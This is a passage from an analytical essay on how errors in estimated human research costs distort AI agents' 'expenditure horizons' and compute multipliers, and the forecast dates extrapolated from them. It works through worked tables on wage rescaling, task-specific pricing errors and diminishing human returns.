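The human cost would have to fall to about 1/32 of the estimate to match the agent's average. Both costs also include up to $100 of GPU time, which a lower wage wouldn't reduce, so the wage would have to be below about $2.40 an hour. No plausible correction is that large. The human estimate may even be too low, because the comparison uses the best attempt on each task and 24 experts shared the eight tasks. A laboratory that had to pay three experts to get one result of that quality would spend about $27,000.

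Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure doesn't use wages. Their *compute multiplier* is the GPU time the best expert needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs to reach it. Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The uncertainty comes mainly from the tasks. Every task had a clear score to aim for, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop wasn't statistically significant and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores.

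### Effects on forecast dates

A forecaster may want to know when agents will reach some dollar threshold, such as a horizon of $1 million. If horizons double every d months, rescaling the human cost by k changes the date by

$$\frac{d\,\log_2 k}{1-\varepsilon}\ \text{months}$$

A human cost above the original estimate lengthens horizons and makes the date earlier, and a lower cost does the opposite. The table uses a doubling time of four months.

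| Human cost relative to the estimate | Change of date if ε = 0 | Change of date if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 27 months |

The four-month doubling time is an assumption, since METR's six models are too few to establish a trend in expenditure horizons. Faster progress would make pricing errors less important. thezvi gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. If the doubling time fell to two months, every figure in the table would halve.

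These shifts can be as large as the gap between two milestones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when it would reach a working day, week, month and year. A 167-hour working month is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week. If the agent curve is flat, a fourfold error in the human cost is therefore about as serious as confusing an agent that can do a week's work with one that can do a month's.

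*The Customer Is the Builder* estimates the uncertainty of its dates by fitting the trend to 10,000 random resamples of the models. Resampling wouldn't detect an error in the human cost behind a dollar horizon, because that error affects every model in every sample. A forecaster has to add a separate range for it.

Setting the threshold in hours reduces the effect of a wage error. If the threshold is 167 hours of a researcher's pay, a fourfold error in the wage raises both the threshold and the horizon. At an elasticity of 0, the error then doesn't change the date, and at 0.5 it moves the date by eight months instead of 16.

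All of these shifts assume that successive models have the same elasticity. If they don't, rescaling changes the trend itself. Suppose model B came out a year after model A. At $10,000 per 1%, the horizon quadrupled in that year, doubling every six months. At $2,500, the horizon did not change, and at $1,000, it fell by more than half. METR's survey gives some reason to expect such differences. It cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models gained mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient.

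### Errors that differ between tasks

A single factor can't correct a comparison across several tasks if the estimated human cost is too low for some tasks and about right for others. Suppose models P and Q both have flat curves, and the analyst later learns that people cost three times as much as estimated on the second task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
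| P, first estimate | $4,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Q, first estimate | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,700 |
| P, corrected | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Q, corrected | $1,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

The correction reverses the order of the arithmetic means, although it doesn't change which model is better on either task. The geometric means keep their order, because tripling the human cost on one of two tasks multiplies both models' means by √3. Jaffe and Sherburn use a geometric mean for their compute multipliers, which often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. Even a geometric mean preserves the order of horizons only if the elasticities are similar.

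Human costs can also differ between improvements to the same program. METR prices every 1% at $2,500, although agents on the speedrun mostly made small adjustments to settings. Those gains should be priced at what it would cost to have a person find similar ones. Two of the records in METR's interviews came mostly from tuning. At record 43's rate of 4 hours per 1%, or roughly $600, Opus 4.8's horizon would be at most $72. At record 38's rate of 53 hours per 1%, or $8,000, it would be about $11,000.

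An average rate makes agents look better than they are if they mainly find improvements that people would also find cheaply. The size of this error probably differs between models. A model that only adjusts settings benefits more from it than one that redesigns how data reaches the GPUs, as GPT-5.5 did.

The record an agent starts from matters for the same reason. At the time of the early records, each 1% gain cost about $200. An analyst who started an agent from one of those records but priced each 1% gain at $2,500 would overstate the agent's horizon by a factor of 12.5 if the agent's curve were flat, and by a factor of about 156 at an elasticity of 0.5.

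### Errors that change over time

A pricing error that grows each year distorts the trend as well as the level. Suppose horizons double every four months at a fixed wage, or eightfold in a year. If an analyst used current pay instead, and pay doubled over the year as it did at OpenAI's British subsidiary, horizons would appear to rise 16-fold with flat agent curves and 32-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. The apparent doubling times would be 3 and 2.4 months, respectively, although the agents had improved no faster.

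Better AI tools for researchers have the opposite effect. If, after a year, assisted researchers needed half as much money for each 1%, the horizon of autonomous agents measured against them would rise only fourfold if the curves were flat, which means doubling every six months. METR calls people working with AI help *hybrid* optimisation and expects it to beat both people and agents working alone, provided people use the models efficiently. It would like to run an experiment to measure this but thinks it would be difficult to organise. Until then, forecasters have to choose between a fixed standard, such as researchers using the tools of 2025, and a current one that is harder to estimate.

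### If human progress also slows down

The straight line for human cost becomes less accurate as agents improve, because the comparison covers a wider range of progress. METR's estimate of a β close to 0 in the Jones model covers only one doubling of speed, and METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The table shows what people would cost if β were 1, meaning that each 1% gain in speed became twice as expensive whenever speed doubled.

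| Gain to match | Cost on a straight line | Cost if β = 1 | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $3,750 | $3,780 | 1.01 |
| Twice as fast | $172,000 | $249,000 | 1.4 |
| Eight times as fast | $517,000 | $1,740,000 | 3.4 |

If an agent makes its gains immediately and then stops improving, these costs are also its horizons. The straight line is accurate enough for METR's current models, but it would understate the horizon of a much stronger agent, making progress from the current models to that agent look slower than it was.

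Diminishing human returns also make the horizon more sensitive to a constant error. If the human curve has an elasticity of η instead of 1, rescaling the human cost by k multiplies the horizon by

$$k^{\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)}$$

For an agent with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the human cost makes the horizon 4 times as long when η is 1, about 6 times as long when η is 0.8, and 64 times as long when η is 0.6. The horizon would therefore be very sensitive to the human cost for future agents whose returns diminish almost as slowly as people's. For those agents, a cost ratio at a stated result would be more informative.
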